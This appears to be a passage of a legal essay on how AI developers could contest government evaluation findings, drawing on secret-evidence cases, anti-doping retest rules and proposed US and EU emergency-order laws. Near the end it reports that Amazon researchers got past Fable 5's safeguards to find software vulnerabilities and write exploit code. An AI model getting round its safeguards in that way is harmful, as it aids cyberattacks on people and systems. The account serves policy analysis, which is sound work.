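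For most disputes, a statute could reasonably give a detailed summary to the developer and the full record to its outside expert, with on-site inspection of material too sensitive to take away. This arrangement may not work for classified evidence, and courts have had to decide what the government owes a person when it withholds such evidence.

### The minimum that courts have required

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, ran a company that made equipment for the US armed forces. In 1953 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on statements from informants he could not question. He lost his job and could not find another in his field. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised officials to deprive him of his profession by such a procedure. The Court wrote that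 when the government seriously harms someone because of disputed facts, that person should see the evidence "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue".

The Court did not decide whether Congress could have explicitly authorised the procedure. *Greene* is therefore most useful against an agency that invents its own secrecy rules. If a statute required CAISI to evaluate models but did not mention secret evidence, the Commerce Department would struggle to defend a ban based on logs nobody outside the government had seen.

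In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit 2014), Ralls, an American firm with Chinese owners, challenged an order to sell four wind-farm projects it had bought in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama had issued the order on national security grounds after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Ralls could present its side to the committee but never saw the evidence against it. The appeals court held that due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence, but the government didn't have to disclose anything classified.

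If an agency classified the whole evaluation, the developer might receive almost nothing under *Ralls*. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the evaluator to prepare an unclassified version of every finding it wants a regulator to use.

European courts go further. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the United Nations listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. He received a summary of the reasons but none of the evidence. In *Kadi II* (C-584/10 P, 2013), the Court of Justice held that the EU courts must check whether at least one of the reasons is specific enough and has a solid factual basis. If the authority has good security reasons for withholding evidence from the person, it can still show the evidence to the court, which then considers whether a summary would be a fair substitute. If the authority withholds the evidence from the court too,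 the court must decide on the disclosed material alone. One of the allegations against Kadi was too vague for him to answer, and the EU produced no evidence to support the others after he replied to them. The Court upheld the annulment of his EU listing.

The approach in *Kadi II* suits AI findings because it deals with each reason separately. An evaluator can keep one test secret without abandoning its whole case, but it can't use that test to make up for weaknesses in the others. The approach works less well where only a judge sees the secret record. A judge can tell that an informant's claim is vague, but probably won't notice that a scoring script has counted the same run twice. Someone with the right technical skills therefore has to examine such evidence on the developer's behalf.

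### What to disclose, and what follows if the evaluator refuses

Each of the four layers of a finding needs its own evidence, so a general duty to disclose "the basis of the decision" would leave too much room for argument. The evaluator should provide the following before the developer has to answer:

| Layer | Disclose to the developer | May go only to its outside expert |
|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Model version, safeguards, settings, harness description, token budget, numbered list of all runs, scores, edited transcripts | Live test items, full transcripts, scoring code, a working copy of the test environment |
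| Inference about capability | The reasoning from the tasks to the claim, elicitation methods, known error rates, results that point the other way, disagreements among the testers | Other developers' results, human scores on secret tasks |
| Judgment of risk | Assumptions about attackers, safeguards and benefits, with a source for each | Threat intelligence, other companies' security plans |
| Legal consequence | The legal power, the findings relied on, the alternatives considered, who decided, any instructions from outside the agency | Normally nothing |

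The evaluator should disclose its error rates even when it thinks they are unimportant. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, argued in its response to the British review that prosecutors should treat errors in probabilistic technology as evidence that may help the defence. An evaluator's false-positive rate could similarly help a developer contest a finding.

The list will have little effect unless withholding evidence has a cost. Excluding the whole finding would often be too severe, because an evaluator may have a legitimate secret and the model may really be dangerous. Leaving the presumption intact would repeat the mistake that courts made with Horizon. A statute could take a middle course:

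> The regulator may not rely on a presumption on any point if the evaluator has withheld evidence that could reasonably affect that point. This does not apply if an independent expert chosen by the developer has had full access to the evidence and could report on it to the tribunal. If the evaluator failed to keep the evidence, the tribunal must give the result no weight unless other evidence confirms it.

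The regulator could still try to prove the point in the ordinary way, for example by calling the person who ran the test. The words "could reasonably affect" would prevent a developer from demanding every email and then claiming to have won because one was missing. The developer would also have to accept reasonable confidentiality terms. If it refused to appoint an expert to examine the secret logs, it couldn't complain that nobody had examined them on its behalf.

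If no outsider could ever see the evidence, an evaluator could rightly object that under this rule it would lose the presumption most often in its most sensitive cases, which may involve the most dangerous models. But the evaluator can keep the presumption by clearing a small pool of experts in advance, which is much easier than finding an expert after a dispute has begun.

If the evaluator reports that a model completed the attack in three of ten runs but refuses to let anyone see the logs of two of those completions, the presumption would cover only the third. That one may be enough if the law restricts any model that can complete the attack at all. If the law restricts only models that reach a particular success rate, the regulator will have to prove the other two completions without the presumption.

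## Retesting a model and rebutting the result

A developer that gets the logs will probably find a fault, because few tests run perfectly. The law then needs rules for which faults matter. Anti-doping law has unusually detailed rules on this because athletes have challenged laboratory results for decades.

### How an athlete contests a positive test

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the code that most international sports follow. A new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*.

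An athlete's urine goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample. Under Article 2.1.2 of WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), two matching results are enough to prove a violation, and so is the A result alone if the athlete waives the second test. If the B sample does not match, the authority may still try to prove doping from other reliable evidence, but it must explain the difference.

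An athlete who attacks the result can study the laboratory's file on the sample, which documents how staff handled and analysed it. Article 3.2.2 presumes that an accredited laboratory followed WADA's International Standard for Laboratories, and the burden of proof then moves in three steps:

1. The athlete must prove, on the balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard.
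2. The athlete must show that the departure "could reasonably have caused" the positive result.
3. The authority must then prove that the departure did not cause it, to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the hearing panel. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than "beyond reasonable doubt".

An athlete can rarely prove that a laboratory's mistake caused a false positive, because that would require the laboratory's own equipment. The athlete can realistically show that the mistake could plausibly have caused one. But no breach of the rules counts against the result automatically, even if the athlete calls it "fundamental".

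The code applies the same approach when officials fail to tell the athlete before opening the B sample, which seems too strict on the athlete. Athletes and their experts attend the opening to watch for mistakes, and they can hardly show what they would have seen if they weren't there. If an AI evaluator runs a retest without letting the developer's expert observe it, the retest should not count against the developer.

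### Three doping cases

Floyd Landis, an American cyclist, finished first in the 2006 Tour de France, but his urine tested positive for testosterone. The French laboratory had used two methods, one that measured the ratio of testosterone to a related hormone and another that measured carbon isotopes, which differ between natural and synthetic testosterone. In the American Arbitration Association's *USADA vs Floyd Landis*, the arbitrators dismissed the charge based on the hormone ratio because the laboratory had not followed the standard. They upheld the charge based on carbon isotopes and banned him for two years.

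Landis appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, where a new panel decided the case afresh in *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA* (2008). His lawyers and an expert had watched the B test. The laboratory could report a positive result if the isotope difference exceeded 3.8 units, a threshold that allowed for measurement error. For one of the substances measured, the difference was 6.14 units in the A sample and 6.39 in the B sample. The panel found that the documents showed, if anything, "less than ideal laboratory practices" in some instances, but no departure from the standard. It also refused to judge the laboratory by the stricter standard some of Landis's experts preferred. In 2010 Landis admitted to years of doping, though he still denied using testosterone in that race.

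A proven fault therefore defeated one charge against Landis, but a second method without that fault was enough to convict him. The sprinter LaTasha Jenkins won because her case had no such second method. According to the American Arbitration Association's *USADA vs Latasha Jenkins*, two accredited laboratories had found a banned steroid in her sample, but the panel set both results aside. Each laboratory had let the same analyst work on both the A and B samples, which the standard then forbade, and the authority could not prove that this had not undermined the results. At the time, an athlete only had to prove a departure from the standard. Jenkins might find it harder to win today, because she would also have to show that the departure could reasonably have caused the result.

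Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier with two Olympic titles, challenged the threshold used in a doping test for growth hormone. The body makes several forms of the hormone in fairly constant proportions, while the injected drug contains only one. The test measures the ratio between forms, and a laboratory reports doping if the ratio exceeds a "decision limit". Both of Veerpalu's samples exceeded it. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013), the panel accepted that the test was reliable and saw many signs that he had doped, but it overturned his three-year ban because the federation had not proved that the decision limits were reliable. AP quotes the panel's finding of "procedural flaws" in the statistical side of the World Anti-Doping Agency's studies. Testing the B sample could not show whether the limits were reliable,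 because the laboratory had compared it with the same limits.

The decision soon affected other athletes. A Finnish disciplinary body had waited for the Veerpalu ruling before deciding the case of another skier, Juha Lallukka, as the Asser International Sports Law Blog recounts. It then cleared him, relying largely on that ruling, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which banned him in 2014 after WADA appealed. WADA had meanwhile promised to recalculate the limits from more samples, FasterSkier reported. If an AI evaluator's danger threshold turned out to rest on bad statistics, that would likewise cast doubt on its findings about every model it had judged by that threshold.

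Another panel later read the Veerpalu ruling narrowly. According to *Cycling doping hGH eight year suspension imposed on Patrick Sinkewitz*, the panel thought the ski federation had lost mainly because its data were late or incomplete. On either reading, an evaluator should have the data behind its threshold ready before it issues a finding.

Since 2015, WADA's code has also presumed that approved test methods and decision limits are scientifically valid, so an athlete in Veerpalu's position would now have to prove the limits wrong. In the 2015 edition, the presumption applied only if WADA had consulted scientists and the method or limit had passed peer review, but the 2027 edition requires only one of the two. Before challenging a method, the athlete must notify WADA, which can join the case and have the Court of Arbitration for Sport appoint a scientific expert.

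Legislators could copy the notice requirement into an AI statute, because a successful attack on a shared protocol affects every developer. They should be more cautious about copying the presumption, because an evaluator can consult experts and still choose a threshold that doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Outside review of the data would be much better evidence that the threshold works. WADA had kept some validation data secret to stop dopers from reverse-engineering the growth hormone test. The Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted this in Veerpalu's case, partly because a peer-reviewed article had described the test and independent experts had checked it. An evaluator that wants to keep its test items secret could earn similar trust by letting outsiders validate them first.

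### The second sample of an AI model

A B sample is useful because it is sealed before anyone knows the result. An AI evaluator should do the same with everything that affects the test: the model's weights, safeguards and hidden instructions, the harness, the test environment, the scoring code, the settings and the random seeds. A developer that doesn't want to leave its weights with a government can keep the sealed copy itself and give the evaluator a hash of it, which the evaluator would check when the model is loaded for the retest.

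A model chooses its words partly at random, and a number called a seed starts the sequence of random choices. A rerun with the same seed, weights and software should in principle follow the original exactly, but small rounding differences between runs on large groups of chips can change one word, after which the rest of the attack may go differently. A rerun that differs from the original log is a reason to examine the log more closely, but it doesn't prove that the log is false.

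A successful replay confirms the record but adds almost no evidence about the model's ability, because it repeats any mistake in the original test. The retester needs new seeds to estimate how often the model succeeds, and should remove only the leftover password to find out whether it explains the result.

The developer may prefer to offer its newest version for the retest, especially if it has trained that version to refuse such attacks. A good result might be a reason to lift a restriction, but it would not show that the original finding was wrong.

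### Grounds of challenge

A developer should have to say what it thinks went wrong, because each kind of mistake needs different evidence and has a different remedy.

| Ground | Evidence the developer needs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong version | A hash or server record that doesn't match the version named in the finding | Withdraw the finding for that version and test the right one |
| Harness fault | The log entry that shows the fault, the protocol rule it broke, and a reason why it could have changed the result | Rerun without the fault |
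| Invalid test items | An expert's check of randomly chosen passes and failures | Remove the bad items and rescore the rest |
| Scoring error | The transcript, the score and the published scoring rule | Correct the score; no new run is needed |
| Statistics | A recalculation from the full list of runs | More runs or a more cautious conclusion |
| Inference from the test to real risk | Tests in more realistic conditions, or expert evidence on how real targets differ | Keep the raw result but narrow or withdraw the conclusion |

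The anti-doping steps work well for a harness fault. Suppose the test protocol forbids passwords in readable files on the simulated network, and the developer's expert finds one. If the transcripts show that the model opened the file before each successful attack, the fault could reasonably have caused the result. The evaluator would then have to prove that the model would have succeeded anyway, most simply by deleting the file and rerunning the test. If the model didn't open the file in any successful run, the challenge fails without a retest.

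The redrafted CAISI clause could include this rule in one sentence:

> If the developer proves a departure from the published protocol that could reasonably have caused the result, the regulator must prove that the result would have been the same without it.

The regulator should have to prove this only to the ordinary civil standard. Anti-doping authorities must meet a higher standard because they accuse a person of misconduct and may end that person's career.

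The sentence does not help a developer who thinks the protocol itself is bad. Landis's experts made this kind of complaint when they argued for a stricter standard. The panel was probably right to reject it, because laboratories need to know which rules to follow. But AI protocols are less settled than isotope measurement, so a tribunal should hear evidence that a protocol does not measure what the evaluator claims. The developer would still have to prove that the finding is probably wrong, as the redrafted clause already requires.

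### What a second result adds

In the earlier example, an evaluator tested 1,000 models and issued 180 adverse findings, half of which were right. Suppose it tests those 180 models again with an equally accurate test. The value of the second result depends on whether the two tests give wrong results for the same models.

| Second test | Dangerous models flagged again | Harmless models flagged again | Share of repeated adverse findings that are right |
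|---|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent of the first test's | 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 90% |
| Half of the first test's false alarms came from a fault that both tests share | 81 of 90 | About 50 of 90 | 62% |
| It repeats all the first test's errors | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 50% |

In the middle row, the shared fault makes the same 45 harmless models fail both tests, and about 5 of the other 45 fail the second test by chance. When two tests agree, a tribunal should therefore ask what they had in common before treating the second as confirmation.

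When two equally good tests with independent errors disagree, their results cancel each other out. The second test clears 90 of the 180 models, and 9 of those 90 are dangerous. That is 10 percent, the same share as before any testing. A favourable retest should therefore not automatically defeat an adverse finding, because that would clear the 9 dangerous models too.

### Who should run the retest

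The original evaluator can usually run a retest fastest. It already has the test environment, and nobody new has to see secret material. Different staff within the evaluator could catch a miscounted run or a wrong model version. But they will probably use the same harness and make the same assumptions, so the second result could easily belong in the bottom row of the table. The evaluator may also be reluctant to find that it was wrong.

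Another country's institute has less reason to protect the original finding than the one that made it. The British and American institutes tested models together in 2024, so retesting abroad is practical when governments want to cooperate. They may not want to, since the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. A foreign institute can also make the same errors as the original one. Many evaluators use Inspect, free testing software from AISI, and a bug in it could affect both American and British results.

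A licensed private verifier could build its own harness and start quickly. The main concern is that a verifier hoping for more work from the developer has a reason to find in the developer's favour. The tribunal should choose the verifier from a list, and the developer should pay into a fund that the tribunal controls.

A panel of experts would be poor at running tests but good at judging what the results mean. If the parties agree that the model finished the simulated attack but disagree about whether a real company would have stopped it, ten more runs on the same network won't settle the dispute. In the Landis case, the first panel appointed its own scientific expert, with both sides' agreement, to observe the reprocessing of the laboratory's raw data. An AI tribunal could appoint its own expert in the same way when the parties disagree about a test harness.

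I think who handles a challenge should depend on its grounds. The original evaluator can correct a scoring error, or retest if it tested the wrong version of the model, as long as the developer's expert can watch. A dispute over the harness or test items should go to an outside body that uses its own harness, and a dispute over real-world risk should go to a panel.

### Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act

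The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on licensed private verifiers. Section 5 applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier to report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

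After an adverse report, the bill sets a quick timetable:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do to carry out the recommended corrective actions.
2. Within 7 more days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a summary of the key findings and the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report by then.

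Section 5 gives the developer no express way to dispute a finding. It could write in its 14-day answer that the verifier is wrong and that it therefore plans to do nothing, but nobody would have to investigate the complaint or correct the report. The developer has no express right to the verifier's supporting materials either, although the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can demand them. A mistaken finding could thus become public before anyone had checked it. (Section 8 provides a hearing, but only on provisional emergency orders.)

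The Under Secretary may order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". A developer could ask for one, but the bill does not oblige the Under Secretary to agree. It also does not require a different verifier, so the same organisation could repeat its mistake.

Reproducing a finding is also harder than the bill suggests, because the bill defines adequate risk control as control that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two competent verifiers could study the same logs and weigh those benefits differently without either making an error. An order to reproduce findings would work better if it specified the test results and capability findings in dispute.

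The licensing rules may make verifiers too cautious. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate risk controls, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. The bill contains no equivalent penalty for being too severe, though a verifier can lose its licence for seriously departing from its approved methods. Because the developer chooses the verifier, the verifier also has a reason to be lenient, but the two pressures may not balance.

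A discussion draft of a separate bill would have CAISI license similar verifiers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions no way to dispute their findings either. Congress could add one to the FRONTIER Act without slowing the process much. The developer could contest a specific finding with evidence in its 14-day answer, and a different verifier would then have to check that finding. The published summary would state that the finding was in dispute. Even if Congress didn't amend the Act, the Under Secretary could probably create such a procedure by regulation.

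### Delay and selective repetition

The best argument against a right to a retest is that developers will abuse it. The cyclist Floyd Landis gave his doping sample in July 2006 and lost his final appeal in June 2008, after a nine-day hearing and then a five-day one. A frontier model may be obsolete sooner than that. If a retest suspended the finding, a developer could sell a dangerous model for most of its commercial life by asking for one.

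A developer could also keep requesting retests until it got the result it wanted. In the running example, the test misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, so the developer of such a model would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one favourable result in ten independent retests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An evaluator could abuse retesting too, by repeating the test until a harmless model failed. The test wrongly flags a harmless model 10 percent of the time, so ten independent attempts would give the evaluator the same 65 percent chance of an adverse result.

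These are good reasons to limit retests, but not to refuse them. A statute could include the following:

> The developer may request one retest within 14 days of receiving the evidence. The parties must fix the version, protocol and number of runs before the retest begins, and the tribunal must settle any disagreement. The retester must report every run. The tribunal must consider the original and retest results together. It may order a further retest only if a fault made the first retest unreliable.

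The statute should also set a deadline for finishing the retest, and a request for one should not by itself suspend the finding.

Combining a retest with the original result can settle a case that ten runs left open. Suppose the law restricts any model that succeeds at least half the time. The original 3 successes in 10 runs could not show whether the model was above or below that threshold. If an equally sound retest records 1 success in 10, the combined result is 4 in 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 42 percent. This gives the developer good evidence that its model succeeds less than 50 percent of the time. The same retest would not help the developer under a law that restricts any model able to complete the attack at all.

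The developer will have run its own tests, and the evaluator usually does not know how many. A developer that submits one favourable test could have discarded nine unfavourable ones. The tribunal should give such a test little weight unless the developer registered it in advance or discloses every comparable test it ran on that version of the model.

Cost can discourage weak challenges. The Court of Arbitration for Sport ordered Landis to pay $100,000 towards the other side's costs. An AI developer could pay for its retest and be reimbursed if the finding turns out to be wrong. For a frontier company, the bill would be trivial compared with the value of an earlier release, so the limit of one retest would do more to discourage weak challenges. The tribunal should be able to waive the cost for a university group that published a modified model.

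## Restrictions imposed before the dispute is decided

A retest, a hearing and an appeal can take months, and in the meantime the law must either allow or forbid use of the model. Either choice can do damage that a later ruling won't repair. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model during its appeal, thousands of people may download them, and no court can get the copies back. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but this doesn't undo an attack the model has already helped with. If a regulator blocks a harmless model, the developer may win its appeal only after competitors have released something better.

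### How much process must come first

George Eldridge received US disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a bad back. In 1972 officials reviewed his medical reports, told him they thought he had recovered, and let him reply in writing. They then stopped the payments. He could have an oral hearing only afterwards, and people who asked for one typically waited more than a year for a decision. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court held that this satisfied due process. It weighed three factors, which US courts still use:

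1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The first factor favors a developer whose harmless model is blocked more strongly than it favored Eldridge in one respect. Eldridge would have received full back pay if he had won, but a developer cannot recover the weeks in which its model would have led the market. Eldridge was much less able to bear his loss, though. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that his family had lost their home and furniture.

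The second factor depends on which part of the finding the developer disputes. The Court thought an oral hearing would add little to reports by medical specialists. A hearing would also add little to complete logs showing that a model finished a simulated attack three times. But if the developer disputes what those runs imply about attacks on real companies, a written reply, even one written in two days, might expose a bad inference.

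The third factor, the government's interest, favours the regulator more than it did in Mathews, because preventing an attack on a hospital is a better reason for acting before the dispute is decided than saving money, which was the government's main aim in that case.

Due process offers little protection against the opposite mistake of leaving a dangerous model on sale. The Supreme Court held in DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989) that the Constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private harm. A future victim therefore can't usually invoke Mathews to demand an interim ban. A legislature that wants to guard against that mistake has to authorize interim bans by statute.

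Invented figures can show how the two mistakes compare. Suppose a hearing takes 45 days. A dangerous model would cause $2 billion of damage in that time, while banning a harmless one would cost the developer and its customers $450 million. A narrower order that disables only the model's hacking tools would prevent 80 percent of the damage and cost a tenth as much as a ban. The table multiplies each amount by its probability and counts the cost of an order only if the model is harmless.

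| Chance that the model is dangerous | Damage a full ban prevents | Cost of a mistaken full ban | Damage the narrow order prevents | Cost of a mistaken narrow order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 million | $225 million | $800 million | $22.5 million |
| 10% | $200 million | $405 million | $160 million | $40.5 million |

At 50 percent, both orders are worthwhile and almost equally good. At 10 percent, the full ban does more harm than good, but the narrow order is still worthwhile. A regulator with weak evidence should therefore look for a narrower restriction before deciding to do nothing.

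### A horse's drug test

The Supreme Court case closest to an AI evaluation concerns a drug test on a racehorse. In June 1976, two days after a harness race at Monticello Raceway in New York, officials told the trainer John Barchi that a urine test had found a drug in his horse. Barchi said he knew nothing about it, and he passed two lie-detector tests. Under New York's racing rules, a trainer was presumed to have drugged the horse or carelessly let someone else do it, unless he could show otherwise. The authorities suspended Barchi for 15 days.

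In Barry v. Barchi (1979), the Court accepted that the state could suspend Barchi, the trainer, before a hearing. The state needed only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi was at least negligent. An expert's report of the positive test, together with the presumption, was enough to establish probable cause. Barchi had also had chances to give investigators his account.

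But New York law set no deadline for the later hearing, and it gave the racing board 30 days after that hearing to decide. A trainer could easily serve all 15 days before anyone ruled on his case. The Court saw little or no public interest in such a delay, and held that the suspension procedure violated due process as applied to Barchi.

A presumption that an evaluation finding is valid can support an interim restriction even while the developer disputes the finding. The hearing must then take place before the restriction has caused most of its harm, which may happen within weeks for a frontier model.

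The Court allowed a longer wait in FDIC v. Mallen (1988). A federal grand jury had indicted James Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him without a hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting it and gave the agency up to 60 more days to decide. The Court unanimously upheld this 90-day schedule. It considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, the government's reason for it, and how likely the suspension was to be mistaken.

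The last point helped the FDIC because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. The Court also thought that a rushed decision might be worse for the suspended official than a careful one. A regulator could make a similar argument if a separate evaluator had tested the model under a published protocol, but its case would be weaker if it relied on an untested report from another company. Ninety days is also a larger share of a model's commercial life than of a banker's career.

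### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's development, its release or the developer's internal use. Some orders would likely follow reports from the private verifiers that section 5 would require. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so a mistaken report could quickly lead to an order.

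The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. A final order requires a full finding that states its factual basis and main reasons in writing.

A finding must include a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods that bear on it, and the assessment must apply those methods to the case. A provisional order may go ahead without an assessment. The rule discourages the Secretary from publishing methods, because the department needs no assessment if it has published none. Congress could improve the section by requiring the department to publish methods within a year of enactment.

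Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March:

- The developer has until 11 March to ask for an expedited hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April.
- The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, after 45 days.
- A final order issued on 10 April would lapse on 9 July, after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it.

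If the Secretary fails to rule on the hearing request by 15 April, the provisional order ends. The Secretary then can't issue a final order, which requires a provisional order to be in force. The Secretary also can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Officials therefore gain nothing by delaying the case, which avoids the flaw in New York's racing law.

At the hearing, the developer receives everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but US procurement rules for suspending government contractors define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrow that meaning, the standard will be close to probable cause. That standard is reasonable for the first 45 days but too low for a ban that the Secretary can keep renewing for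 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the right to a hearing covers only the provisional order.

A developer with new evidence, such as a favourable retest, can apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift an order, or part of one, that is no longer needed. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs.

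The weakest part is the period before a court can intervene. Except on constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until a final one is issued. If the Secretary imposes a provisional ban, lets it run for 45 days and then drops the matter, no judge will decide whether the statute allowed it. A lawsuit against a final order suspends it only if the court says so. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to ten years in prison, so few companies would test a doubtful order by ignoring it.

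### Interim measures in the EU

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose model before opening proceedings for a fine. These measures can include keeping the model off the market. The Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

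Under Article 5(3), the Commission has to show both a breach and an emergency. A provider that filed its paperwork late has probably broken the Act, but the lateness creates no emergency. Article 5(3) also doesn't cover a dangerous model whose provider has followed every rule. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act depends on risk and doesn't require a breach.

Article 5(3) sets no expiry date and no deadline for a hearing. General EU law fills some of the gaps by requiring the Commission to give reasons for its decisions and normally to hear a company before taking a measure against it. But the provider gets access to the Commission's file with the preliminary findings, which may come long after the interim ban. In EU competition law, by contrast, Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 requires interim measures to run for a specified period, and a drafter should copy that rule.

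A provider could also argue that the Commission can't give itself this power through an implementing regulation. The AI Act lets the Commission request restrictions on a model but doesn't expressly mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The Commission would probably cite Camera Care v. Commission (792/79 R, 1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention one. The Court required such measures to be temporary and urgent, and to respect the company's procedural rights. If judges apply Camera Care to AI, they may read a time limit into Article 5(3), which lacks one.

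The provider can ask the EU's General Court to suspend the measure, but it has to show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. The court usually treats lost money as reparable, so the provider would need evidence that the ban threatens its survival or would make it permanently lose its place in the market.

### Review before release, and a kill switch

The American AI Security Act would restrict models before anyone had made a finding about them. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New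 Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency could extend the review once, by 30 days.

A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its 60-day deadline. This protects developers from an endless review, but it shifts the risk of delay to the public, because a dangerous model could be released simply because an understaffed agency didn't finish in time. The agency may also rush its recommendations to meet the deadline. The 60 days should start only when evaluators have working access to the model, because otherwise a developer could use up the time by providing access slowly.

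This bill delays every covered model, including the harmless ones. An emergency order affects only a suspected model, but usually comes after release. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, only a review before release can prevent the harm. The case for making every hosted model wait is weaker, because the developer can still switch it off after release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives loss of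 control as one emergency that would justify an order. A company without the required switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Penalties that large would make a right to a quick hearing especially important.

### The June 2026 export controls

The US government has imposed one interim restriction on frontier models, without using any of these procedures. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

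Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

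#### Legal basis

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by lawyers at Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The government often sends such letters privately to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

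Neither provision fits well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Someone who prompts the model and reads its answer also never receives its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "exported" anything. Three official advisory opinions had treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, which transfers some of the technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

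#### Reasons and testing

The letter didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The evidence turned out to come from Amazon, whose researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive had passed the information to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

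Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic says no tester had found a method that broadly defeated them. No public evaluation finding supported the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, after the order took effect, the company found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The company also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

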